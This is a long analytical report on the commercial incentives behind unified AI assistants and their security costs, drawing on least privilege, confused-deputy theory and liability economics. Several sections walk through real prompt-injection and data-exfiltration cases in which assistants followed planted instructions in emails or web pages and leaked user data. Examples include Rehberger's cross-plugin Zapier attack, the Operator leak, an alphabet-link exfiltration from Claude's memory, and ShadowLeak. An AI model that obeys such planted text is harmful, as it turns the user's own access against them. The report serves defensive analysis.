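# Commercial incentives behind unified AI assistants and their security costs

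## Unified assistants and the case for separating privileges

A unified assistant is an AI product in which one conversational persona handles many kinds of task, usually with shared context and shared access to the user's accounts. Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies merged chat, web browsing, coding, email and shopping into products of this kind. Since the 1970s, security engineers have recommended nearly the opposite, which is to build a system from separate parts and give each part only the access its task needs. The conflict matters because an assistant often reads text that strangers wrote and then acts with its user's authority.

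To carry out the request "read today's email and book the trip it mentions", an assistant has to read every message that arrived today, since any of them could concern the trip, and then read airline and hotel pages. It has to keep the dates in memory while it compares fares, and it will choose better if it can also draw on older conversations in which the user said they hate early flights. It needs the mailbox login, a payment card, and probably an airline account. Finally, it has to fill in passenger details, pay, and perhaps reply to whoever sent the email.

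### Four things a product can unify

Nothing in that list requires one program to do all of it. A product can unify four different things, and a vendor can decide on each separately.

| Layer | The trip request, unified | The trip request, separated |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The user talks to one assistant throughout | The user opens a mail tool, then a travel tool |
| Context and memory | The whole inbox stays in view while the assistant shops | The booking part receives a destination, dates and a budget |
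| Credentials | One agent can use the mailbox, the airline account and the card | The mail part can only read mail; the booking part can only spend up to a limit |
| Place where actions run | Mail, browser and files share one machine | The browser runs on its own machine, away from the user's files |

A single persona does not require the other three. Benson, in *Why a unified chat assistant is hard* (2025), counted five roles behind the one chat box that customers expect, from neutral question-answering to workflow automation, each with its own technical needs. Benson expected vendors to swap models behind the same conversation.

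ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that OpenAI released in July 2026, presents the user with one assistant but divides its privileges among separate components. Shlok (2026) reconstructed this design from outside in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*. A separate service keeps past conversations and returns excerpts on request, and the agent cannot rewrite the user's memory profile. The agent works on an isolated cloud computer, while the web browser runs elsewhere and stores the user's logins in a profile that the agent never sees. The browser boundary is weaker than it looks, since Shlok signed in to Google during one task and found a new task already signed in. The agent could not copy the password, but a later task could still use the account, within whatever site permissions applied.

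### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of the security engineers' position in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on controlling who may use what on a shared computer. One of their eight design principles is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage from mistakes, though it does not prevent them, and it leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

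Separation means dividing a system into parts with enforced boundaries, so that taking over one part does not give control of the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder describe one way to do this, the protected subsystem, a bundle of programs and data that outsiders can reach only through designated entry points. A mail reader built this way might have an entry point that returns a travel date but none that returns the inbox. Saltzer and Schroeder also list a narrower principle, separation of privilege, under which an action needs two keys held by different people, like a bank's safe-deposit box. An approval prompt that asks the user to confirm before the assistant pays is a two-key scheme.

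Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles could support a unified assistant. They argue that protection has to be easy to use, so that people apply it "routinely and automatically". A user who must carry booking details between four apps, each with its own login, may well give up and hand one app every password. A unified persona is therefore not a security mistake in itself. But they add that people make fewer errors when their mental picture of the protection matches the mechanism, and someone who talks to a single assistant has little reason to picture compartments behind it.

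Least privilege is also harder to apply to a general assistant than to a phone app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody can write that policy until the user makes the request, and the next request needs a different policy. Arranging a trip from an email is harder still, because the destination and dates are in the email, so the assistant can't determine what access it needs until it has read text written by somebody else. This problem would exist even if companies had no commercial motive to build unified assistants.

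Programs that hold more authority than the people directing them are also an old security problem. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers allowed a compiler (a program that translates source code) to write files in the system directory where it was kept, so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

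Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running partly on the user's authority and partly on its own, with no way to specify which applied to a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that both designate a file and grant access to it. With capabilities, a user could have misdirected the compiler only by supplying a token for the billing file, which an ordinary user would not have.

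### Indirect prompt injection

An assistant with access to a mailbox and a payment card is a deputy in the same position, and an attacker can use ordinary prose to trick it into misusing that access. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot.

1. An attacker writes instructions into something that the assistant will probably read, such as an email or a web page, often where people will not notice them.
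2. The user makes an innocent request, such as the one about the trip.
3. The product fetches the attacker's text and adds it to the language model's input, alongside the request.
4. The model follows the planted text as if it were part of the task.
5. The product carries out the resulting actions with the user's access. It might forward private mail, or pay for something.

Greshake and colleagues had already named assistants that read and send email as targets. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reproduces a 2025 attack in which outside researchers wrote an email addressed to ChatGPT's users but meant for ChatGPT itself. The researchers claimed in the email that the assistant had full authorization to retrieve employee profiles, and told it to submit a name and address to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests when the user asked for deep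 research on "my emails from today", which closely resembles the first half of the trip request.

Engineers have solved similar problems before. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the telephone network once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so callers could whistle commands into the phone. A new standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Similarly, parameterised queries fix values as data so that a database engine can never run them as commands.

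Language models have no such second channel. A model's input is one sequence of tokens (word fragments). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the user's request and the stranger's email enter that sequence together and pass through the same layers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that the model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", whose flaw may never be fixable, although the flaw in Hardy's compiler was.

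Developers label the parts of the input by source and train models to give outside content less authority. The labels help, but not reliably. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal state, which source the model attributes a passage to. By this measure, the model attributed text that sounded like the user to the user, even when it was labeled as outside content. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier could still tell instructions from data after changes of content and format, but this did not show which internal change would alter the model's next action. The two results don't fully agree,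 but on either account, labeling a stranger's email as outside content does not guarantee how the assistant will act on it.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker needs more than a confused agent to steal data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out (exfiltration). An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction to collect private data and send it to the attacker.

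Merging products can easily give one assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, even if nobody adds a new capability. A mail summariser that cannot send anything has only the first two. A browsing agent that is not signed in to anything has only the last two, since just opening a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. If a vendor puts both behind one persona with one shared context, the merged assistant has all three.

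Even an assistant's memory can supply the private data. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack by Ayush Paul on ordinary Claude chat, which remembers past conversations and can fetch web pages. Anthropic had limited fetching to addresses from the user, search results, or links on pages Claude had already fetched. Paul exploited the links by building a site with one for each letter of the alphabet and having Claude follow them to spell out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

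Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to communicate externally or change something. Willison's version doesn't include the ability to change something, but the trip shows why it matters, since a planted instruction could make the assistant book a worthless hotel without leaking any data. In Meta's own example, a travel assistant has both web search and access to the user's private information, so the user has to confirm every reservation and payment. Meta offers the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a replacement.

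David C repeats a stricter idea from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If this rule is taken literally, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email may do only what the stranger may do, which does not include charging the user's card. The trip request could then no longer run as one process, and a designer would have to separate the part that reads from the part that pays. Several research designs now do something like this.

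All of this would matter much less if the attack stopped working, and models have become better at resisting it. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts, drawn from 72 scenarios, succeeded against three recent Claude models. The models were running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in its "auto mode", which screens actions automatically instead of asking the user about each one. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described a malicious software package that he doubted any version of auto mode could catch.

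The result is impressive compared with the 50 percent of a year earlier, but it comes from a coding tool, not an assistant that reads mail and shops. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent, assuming the attempts were drawn at random. Real attackers don't choose at random; they look for whatever the test left out. When Ye and colleagues tried ordinary injections on an earlier set of models, nearly all the models resisted at least 98 percent of them. When a passage in the style of the model's own reasoning was added, more than half of the attacks succeeded on every model. A limit on what the assistant can reach would have held against both kinds of attack.

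### Who or what caused the merging?

The vendors know about the danger, yet they built assistants that invite open-ended requests. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to limit an agent to the data its task needs, and warns that an instruction such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes hidden attacks easier. This advice follows the least-privilege rule but leaves much of the work of applying it to the customer.

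One explanation for unified assistants is commercial. A vendor may gain customers from a merged product while other people bear part of the losses from a break-in, a pattern economists have studied in older software. Another explanation is that users wanted a unified assistant, and Benson's single chat box is some evidence for that. A third is that nobody can write the access policy before the request arrives, and booking a trip from an email requires moving information from the mailbox to the booking.

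These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things. Demand for a single persona explains the first layer but little about the other three. If it were the only cause, vendors would have kept logins and memory separate wherever users would hardly notice. If technical limits were decisive, separated designs would have failed or lost too much usefulness, no matter who tried them. Commercial pressure is the better explanation where a vendor knew the risk, could have used a workable separated design, and still made the merged one the default.

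## Why a vendor may gain from weaker separation

A break-in to a merged assistant can cost its customers, or people who never chose the product, more than it costs the vendor. Economists call these outside losses externalities because they fall on someone other than the party who made the decision.

### Who pays when security fails

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson brought this reasoning to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do.

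The paper opens with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and widespread fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Four countries are a small sample, and their banks surely differed in other ways. Still, American banks probably did better because they spent their money more carefully, which the liability rule gave them a reason to do.

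Software markets also reward vendors for shipping early. Anderson pointed out that a program becomes more useful as more people adopt it, that the first copy costs millions while later copies cost almost nothing, and that customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a vendor that ships an insecure product first can beat one that ships a secure product later. Anderson called the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational under these conditions.

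Vendors also compete for outside developers, who dislike strict access rules because they make programs harder to write. Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses, had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator rights, so the controls often made no difference.

Patching afterwards doesn't fully repair the damage. Suppose a system has a million bugs, and in one year its defenders find 100,000 of them while a lone attacker finds one. The chance that the defenders have found the attacker's bug is only 10 percent. Anderson thought one solution was to make the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely for bugs, which is a form of separation. But Anderson doubted that platform vendors would do this soon, because it would make their platforms less attractive to developers.

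Not all of this applies to AI assistants. An assistant doesn't become much more useful to one person when other people use it too, and each answer uses some of the vendor's computing power. The point about developers probably does apply, since shops and software firms have the most reason to build connectors for the assistant with the most users.

### Buyers cannot inspect the boundaries

Customers mostly can't see how well a product separates its parts, so they can't choose to pay more for the safer one. Anderson explained the consequences with the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. In the model, a hundred good cars are worth $3,000 each and a hundred bad ones, the "lemons", are worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000, but at that price no owner of a good car will sell. Once buyers notice this,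 the price falls to $1,000 and only lemons sell.

Customers can't easily inspect an assistant's security boundaries. Shlok had to probe ChatGPT Work from outside to work out where it keeps a user's logins, and few customers will do that before subscribing. A vendor that spends money on separating credentials therefore has trouble charging for it, because a competitor can advertise "enterprise-grade security" without separating them.

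Independent testing is the usual remedy, but it matters who pays for the tests. Under an early scheme, the Orange Book, the US government relied on its own evaluations. Under the later Common Criteria the vendor pays, and Anderson argued that this encourages vendors to shop for the most lenient evaluator. None of the half-dozen or so disputed evaluations he had worked on had proved satisfactory. Anthropic also commissioned its own August 2026 test of prompt injection. That gives Willison good reason to want someone else to confirm the result, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

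### Why users skip precautions

Even people who understand a risk may sensibly do nothing about it. Herley (2009), then at Microsoft Research, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore security advice are usually right to, because following it requires daily effort from everyone while an attack harms only a few. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. That averages about one second a day per user, so any daily precaution that takes longer wastes more time than the attack does.

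Herley estimated that phishing, which uses fake websites to collect passwords, cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online. If those people spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so checking often saved users no money.

The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts. Herley's $15.9 billion is about $88 per person, so prompts that take each user a minute a day would have to prevent about $88 of losses per user per year to justify the interruption. The same objection applies to OpenAI's advice to give an agent only the data its task needs, since the user has to think about access before every request.

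Herley counted money and time, but a leaked mailbox can't be refunded the way a stolen payment can, so the losses from assistants may be worse. Herley's argument also concerns precautions that take up users' attention, and a boundary that works silently, such as a browser that never reveals passwords to the agent, takes up none. If Herley is right, vendors are the ones who can easily reduce the risk, and relying on warnings and prompts leaves the work to the people least likely to do it.

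### Bundling and switching costs

Selling several tools together can raise revenue even when the tools have no connection. Suppose Ana would pay up to $15 a month for a coding assistant and $5 for an email assistant, and Ben would pay the reverse. A vendor selling the tools separately earns the most by charging $15 for each, which brings in $30 a month. If it sells only the pair, for $20, both buy it and the vendor collects $40.

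This gives a vendor a reason to sell the tools together, but no reason to share credentials or memory between them. Vendors have long sold word processors and spreadsheets together in office suites while keeping them as separate programs.

Switching costs are a better explanation for shared memory. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the value of a firm's customer base should equal the total cost of its customers switching to a competitor. An assistant that has learned a user's airline preferences, colleagues and writing habits is harder to leave than one that keeps no memory. Each service the user connects makes leaving harder still, because a rival would need its own connectors and permissions.

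Microsoft Passport, a single login for many websites, shows how convenience, lock-in and risk can come from the same design. By 2001 it had 40 million users, who no longer had to invent a password for every shop. Anderson thought Microsoft's real aim was to control the markets for web servers and purchasing information, because it could record what people did across participating sites and those sites depended on its login server. Microsoft also stored every user's credit card details in one place, which Anderson called "a huge target".

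Lock-in is weak evidence of motive, though, because a vendor that cared only about quality would also want its assistant to remember users' preferences. An assistant books better trips when it knows that its user hates early flights.

### An invented example

All the figures below are invented. They are there to show how a vendor's interest can part from everyone else's.

Suppose a vendor merges its email and shopping assistants, which adds $72 million a year to its revenue and $100 million a year to losses from break-ins. The vendor bears 10 percent of those losses through refunds, support calls and a damaged reputation, and users bear the rest. The vendor gains 72 − 10 = $62 million a year, but the vendor and its users together lose 100 − 72 = $28 million a year.

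More generally, if *R* is the added revenue, *L* the added losses and *s* the share of losses that the vendor bears, the vendor gains *R* − *sL* from merging the products. It will merge them as long as *s* is below *R*/*L*, which is 72 percent here.

A vendor can also present a single persona and keep boundaries underneath. Suppose doing so cuts the losses to $20 million but annoys some customers, so revenue rises by only $57 million.

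| $ million a year | Merged without boundaries | Merged with boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Added revenue | 72 | 57 |
| Added losses | 100 | 20 |
| Vendor's 10% of the losses | 10 | 2 |
| Vendor's gain | 62 | 55 |
| Total for vendor and users | −28 | +37 |

The version with boundaries is $65 million better in total, but the vendor prefers the version without them because it earns $7 million more. A much smaller change in liability would change this choice. Boundaries cost the vendor $15 million in revenue and prevent $80 million of losses, so the vendor gains from them once it bears more than 15/80 of the losses, or about 19 percent. A liability rule that is far too weak to stop mergers could therefore still make vendors separate what they merge.

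These totals leave out a benefit to customers, many of whom would have paid more than the price because the assistant saves them time. If this surplus were $40 million for the merger without boundaries, the total would be 72 + 40 − 100 = +$12 million, and the merger would be worth having. Any surplus above $28 million makes the total positive. In that case, a law that made the vendor pay for every loss could do harm, because the vendor would lose $28 million and cancel a useful product unless it could raise the price.

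Better-informed customers would also change the result. With the $40 million surplus, the merged product is worth $112 million to users. If they knew that break-ins would cost them $90 million, they would pay at most $22 million. After its own $10 million of losses, the vendor would keep $12 million, which equals the net gain for everyone combined. The conflict therefore depends on customers bearing losses they don't foresee. Better information wouldn't protect third parties, however, because someone whose private letter sits in a friend's mailbox has no say in which assistant the friend uses.

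### Windows and the iPhone

Windows is a useful test because Microsoft first left a boundary weak, later strengthened it, and published data on the results. In *User Account Control* (2008), Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core operating system, reported that 75 percent of Windows machines had a single account with full administrator rights. The first account on a new machine was an administrator by default, and developers came to assume that their programs could change anything. Microsoft's *User Account Control Technical Reference* explains that every program an administrator starts can potentially use those rights, so even browsing the web and reading email can become unsafe.

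Companies, unlike households, commonly used restricted accounts. Restricting employees' accounts reduced calls to the help desk and the cost of running the machines, both of which the company paid for.

In a January 2002 memo on "Trustworthy Computing", Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Windows already dominated the desktop, so the timing fits Anderson's account of vendors that fix security after they have won the market. But Microsoft may simply have been responding to the damaging worms that had spread through Windows machines in 2001. The main change to home users' accounts did not come until Windows Vista in 2007.

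Vista's User Account Control gave an administrator two sets of rights at login. Programs normally ran with the limited set. When a program needed more rights, the screen switched to a protected mode and showed an approval prompt. In the first months, half of all sessions had at least one prompt, and 775,312 different programs triggered them. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks triggering prompts had fallen 78 percent, to 168,149. The share of sessions with a prompt fell to 33 percent, partly because people install less software as a machine gets older.

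The prompts were a poor check on what users were doing. Consumers with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of them, and 91 percent after Vista's first service pack. Many prompts concerned something the user had just asked for, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in one of Microsoft's lab studies, only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some had forgotten seeing one.

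The prompts had more effect on developers. Microsoft had designed the new account type to push them to write programs that need fewer rights. Fathi's figures come from customers who agreed to share data, so they may not represent everyone, but a drop of 78 percent strongly suggests that most of those programs had never needed administrator rights. Their developers had used the rights because doing so was easy and had no drawback for them.

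Microsoft then partly relented. Computerworld described the feature as one of the most hated in Vista and reported that Microsoft had promised 29 percent fewer prompts in Windows 7. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that, under the new default, Windows would ask when a program tried to change the computer but not when the user changed Windows settings. Some of the prompts removed were pointless duplicates, and clearer wording raised the share of people who could explain a prompt to 83 percent in testing. Still, Microsoft had decided to strengthen security and then relaxed it when customers complained, much as the theory predicts when a security boundary reduces usage.

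The iPhone suggests that the market doesn't always punish separation. When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, each app ran in a sandbox, a compartment that kept it from accessing other apps' files. Customers still bought the phones in very large numbers, and developers wrote apps for them despite the restrictions.

Apple had advantages that Microsoft lacked. Its app store had no old programs that a sandbox would break, and isolation rarely got in the way of single-purpose apps. Apple also profited from controlling the apps, because developers had to sell through its store and pay it a commission. The iPhone therefore narrows the incentive theory rather than contradicting it. A vendor will build strong boundaries when they lose it few sales or support its own business. Those conditions are less likely to hold for a general assistant, which has to move information between tasks.

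### Who bears the losses from AI assistants

Vendors' terms leave much of the loss with the customer. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for everything they submit and for all "Actions", meaning what the service does on their behalf, such as operating software. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, records Anthropic's warning that these actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended". Anthropic defines Actions as based on the user's inputs, so a lawyer might argue that the clause doesn't cover an action caused by a stranger's hidden instruction, though the wording doesn't settle the question.

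OpenAI's general terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months or $100, according to ConductAtlas. The business-use addendum to its European terms sets the cap at the greater of the two and excludes indirect damages and loss of data, as far as the law allows. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240, however much an attacker took. Loyal Agents, an April 2026 comparison of consumer AI terms, lists a liability cap for xAI's Grok as well.

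Vendors accept some liability toward business customers. OpenAI promises in its *Service terms* (2026) to cover customers who build on its models against certain claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, though that is a different risk from a break-in.

A new European Union law will move part of the loss back to vendors within days. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence.

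Suppose that a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant delete a user's family photos, and that no backup exists. The user has a fairly strong claim under the new rules:

- A cybersecurity weakness can count as a defect, and a warning in the manual does not cure it.
- The vendor cannot rely on a contractual cap, and the attacker's part in the damage does not reduce what the vendor owes. Fault on the user's side can.
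- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the user shows that it is likely.
- The vendor can escape by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That would be hard to argue about indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023.

If the same instruction makes the assistant forward the mailbox to a stranger or pay for a worthless hotel, the claim is much weaker, because the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. In the recitals, the European Union distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data and says that purely financial loss and privacy violations should not by themselves trigger liability. Victims can still turn to data protection law, contract law or their bank.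 But stolen data and bad purchases are two of the most typical losses from a hijacked assistant, and the directive hardly changes how much of those losses the vendor bears.

The directive also depends on national laws, because an individual generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, of the 27 member states, had finished their laws. Twelve had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).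 Courts will also have to decide when an online assistant that was already on sale and changes every few weeks counts as a new product.

The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022, which might have filled some of the gaps, but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want such rules back, while a leading centre-right member considers the existing AI Act sufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) observes that incidents with AI agents have sharpened the dispute. For now, a vendor's share of the losses depends mostly on its own terms and on older law.

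### Three explanations and what each predicts

A vendor's incentive to merge doesn't prove that the incentive decided the design, since technical need or user demand could also explain it. Each of these three explanations predicts boundaries in different places.

| Explanation | Where boundaries should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor incentives | Vendors leave them out where they reduce usage, and add them where buyers pay for them or the law requires them | A vendor makes a costly boundary the default for consumers though no buyer or regulator asked for it |
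| Technical need | Vendors merge access only where a task requires it, and keep it apart elsewhere | A separated design does the same tasks about as well, or tasks share access that none of them needs |
| User demand | People grant broad access even when no vendor profits, for example in free software they run themselves | People choose narrow access when it is equally convenient |

A merged product alone is weak evidence for choosing between the three explanations. OpenAI's 2026 merger of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, for instance, would be expected under all three. It is more useful to know which logins the parts share, what the default setting allows, whether a stricter version exists, and who can get it.

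Vendor incentives and user demand are the hardest pair to tell apart because a vendor normally profits by giving people what they want. Free software helps separate them, since it removes most of the profit and leaves the demand. Even then, people who grant broad access may not know what they are risking, so their choice shows that they want the convenience, but not that they would accept the losses if they understood them.

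Technical need is easier to test. One can check whether a vendor, competitor or research group has built a separated assistant that handles the trip request at a tolerable cost.

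## From ChatGPT plugins to ChatGPT agent, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI first let ChatGPT call outside services in March 2023, through plugins. In early 2025 it released two agents, one for operating websites and one for research, and that July it combined them. OpenAI published its reasons and safeguards along the way, so this history offers some evidence about why it combined the agents.

### Plugins in a shared conversation

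The launch announcement, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, listed twelve outside services. Users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation. ChatGPT then put a description of each enabled plugin into the model's input, and the model decided when to call it. A user who enabled both the travel site Expedia and Zapier, a service that can access a user's mail, files and workplace chat, could handle email and flights in one conversation.

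OpenAI also ran two tools of its own and restricted both. Its web browser could request pages but not submit forms. Its code interpreter, which ran programs that the model wrote, had no internet access, and OpenAI accepted that this made it less useful. But these restrictions applied to each tool separately. Whatever a tool returned went into the shared conversation, where it could influence the model's next call to a different tool.

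OpenAI knew from its own testers that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injections, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received. It gave demand as one reason for going ahead, writing that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out.

### One plugin could trigger another

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to steal a summary of an email through ChatGPT. Willison (2023) called it the first working demonstration he had seen of a prompt injection stealing private data through plugins.

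Rehberger had noticed earlier that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights with the Expedia plugin, although the user had only asked it to open the page. An unwanted flight search does little harm, so he looked for a plugin with more access and chose Zapier. He explained the attack on his blog, in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page through a browsing plugin.
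2. The page contains planted instructions, and ChatGPT follows them.
3. ChatGPT fetches the user's latest email through Zapier and summarises it.
4. ChatGPT adds the summary to a web address that belongs to the attacker, and the browsing plugin opens that address, which delivers the summary.

Both plugins worked as intended. The browsing plugin opened pages, and Zapier returned mail to a user who had authorised it. As Rehberger pointed out, ChatGPT was the confused deputy. He named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after an older attack in which a website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. A ban on submitting forms, like the one OpenAI had put on its own browser, would not have stopped the attack, because the data was sent in the request for a page.

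In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act in someone's account without their password. He tried a few and found others besides Zapier that an attacker could exploit. A malicious page could use one of them, Chat with Code, to steal a programmer's private code or make it public.

Zapier and OpenAI fixed the problems one at a time. Zapier added a confirmation step that only the logged-in user could complete, because an attacker could have told ChatGPT to click an ordinary link. OpenAI removed Chat with Code from its store. In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, Rehberger still hoped for platform-wide protection. He had proposed that plugins should not be able to call each other by default, and that OpenAI should isolate the model that reads untrusted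 text from the one with privileges.

ChatGPT could also leak data by loading an image from an attacker's server, because an image's address can contain text. Rehberger reported this in April 2023, and OpenAI classified it as something it would not fix, according to Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. In December, OpenAI added a check on whether an image was safe to load. Willison thought the solution was half-baked, partly because the iPhone app did not have it yet.

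This sequence fits the theory of externalities fairly well. The weakness came from the way ChatGPT mixed the output of different services, but one of those services, Zapier, made the first repair. Every other plugin developer had to think of doing the same. OpenAI may have made changes that Rehberger couldn't see.

Users may not have wanted the plugins they had asked for. In June 2023 Willison wrote that he used OpenAI's own browser and code interpreter every day, but had not kept using any outside plugin. This is only one person's experience, though OpenAI has since retired plugins.

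### Operator and deep research as separate products

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which controlled a web browser on OpenAI's servers. It looked at screenshots and clicked, scrolled and typed as a person would, so it could order from a shop that had never built a connector. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a research preview for American subscribers to the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month. Operator had its own website, separate from ChatGPT.

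When a site needed a password or card number, Operator was supposed to hand the browser to the user, and OpenAI did not record what the user typed. Operator was also supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as webmail, it paused whenever the user stopped watching, a safeguard OpenAI called "watch mode".

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reported that Operator without safeguards made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including a medication reminder with the wrong date. Asking users for confirmation reduced this risk by about 90 percent.

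OpenAI also tried 31 injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. The unprotected model was susceptible to 62 percent of them and the final model to 23 percent. A separate monitor, which watched the screen for planted instructions, caught 76 of 77 other attempts. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. At this rate, a task of 50 screens would set off a false alarm about 15 percent of the time, assuming the alarms are independent.

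Deep research, released ten days after Operator, had nearly the opposite abilities. It spent 5 to 30 minutes reading web pages, sometimes hundreds, then wrote a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it could read the open web and any files the user uploaded. It could not sign in to websites or fill in forms, and the code it wrote ran without internet access.

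OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how an attacker might steal data from a user who includes a secret access key in a question. A malicious page could tell the agent to put the key into a web address and open it. OpenAI therefore did not let deep research open arbitrary addresses, a limit meant to hold even after a successful injection. It also trained the model to resist malicious instructions. On a set of simple text attacks, the highest success rate for any type fell from about 4 percent to 0.5 percent, though OpenAI expected real attacks to be more advanced.

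For the trip request at the start of this report, deep research could compare hotels but not book one, while Operator could make the booking. Keeping the two products separate did not make Operator safe, because once a user had signed in to a website, Operator had all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself.

In February 2025, Rehberger showed in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Operator* that a web post could make Operator leak a user's private data. He asked Operator to look into a post on a site where anyone can write. Instructions in the post made it copy the user's private email address from another site, where the user was signed in, and enter it on a page that Rehberger controlled. The same method worked on several sites, and on a travel site it exposed a home address and phone number.

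Operator's defences often worked. When Rehberger tried to make it change account settings, it asked for confirmation in nearly every test. But the confirmations mostly protected steps that looked consequential, such as submitting a form, and his attack did not need such a step. He told OpenAI about three weeks before publishing, and the demonstrations stopped working roughly two weeks later. Rehberger expected others to find new ways around the defences, and advised people not to give Operator access to their main email account. Willison (2025) was also uneasy that Operator stayed signed in between sessions unless the user remembered to clear it.

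### Connecting deep research to a mailbox

By June 2025, users could connect deep research to Gmail and other services, which gave it access to the private data it had mostly lacked in February. The security firm Radware then found the email attack that OpenAI said worked in half of the tests.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports a higher figure, with the final version of the attack succeeding every time in repeated tests. Radware had sent OpenAI an improved version a day after its first report, so the two companies may have tested different emails. Radware also sells protection for AI agents and benefits from alarming results. But even the 50 percent that OpenAI acknowledges is very high for an attack that needs only an email and an ordinary request to research the inbox.

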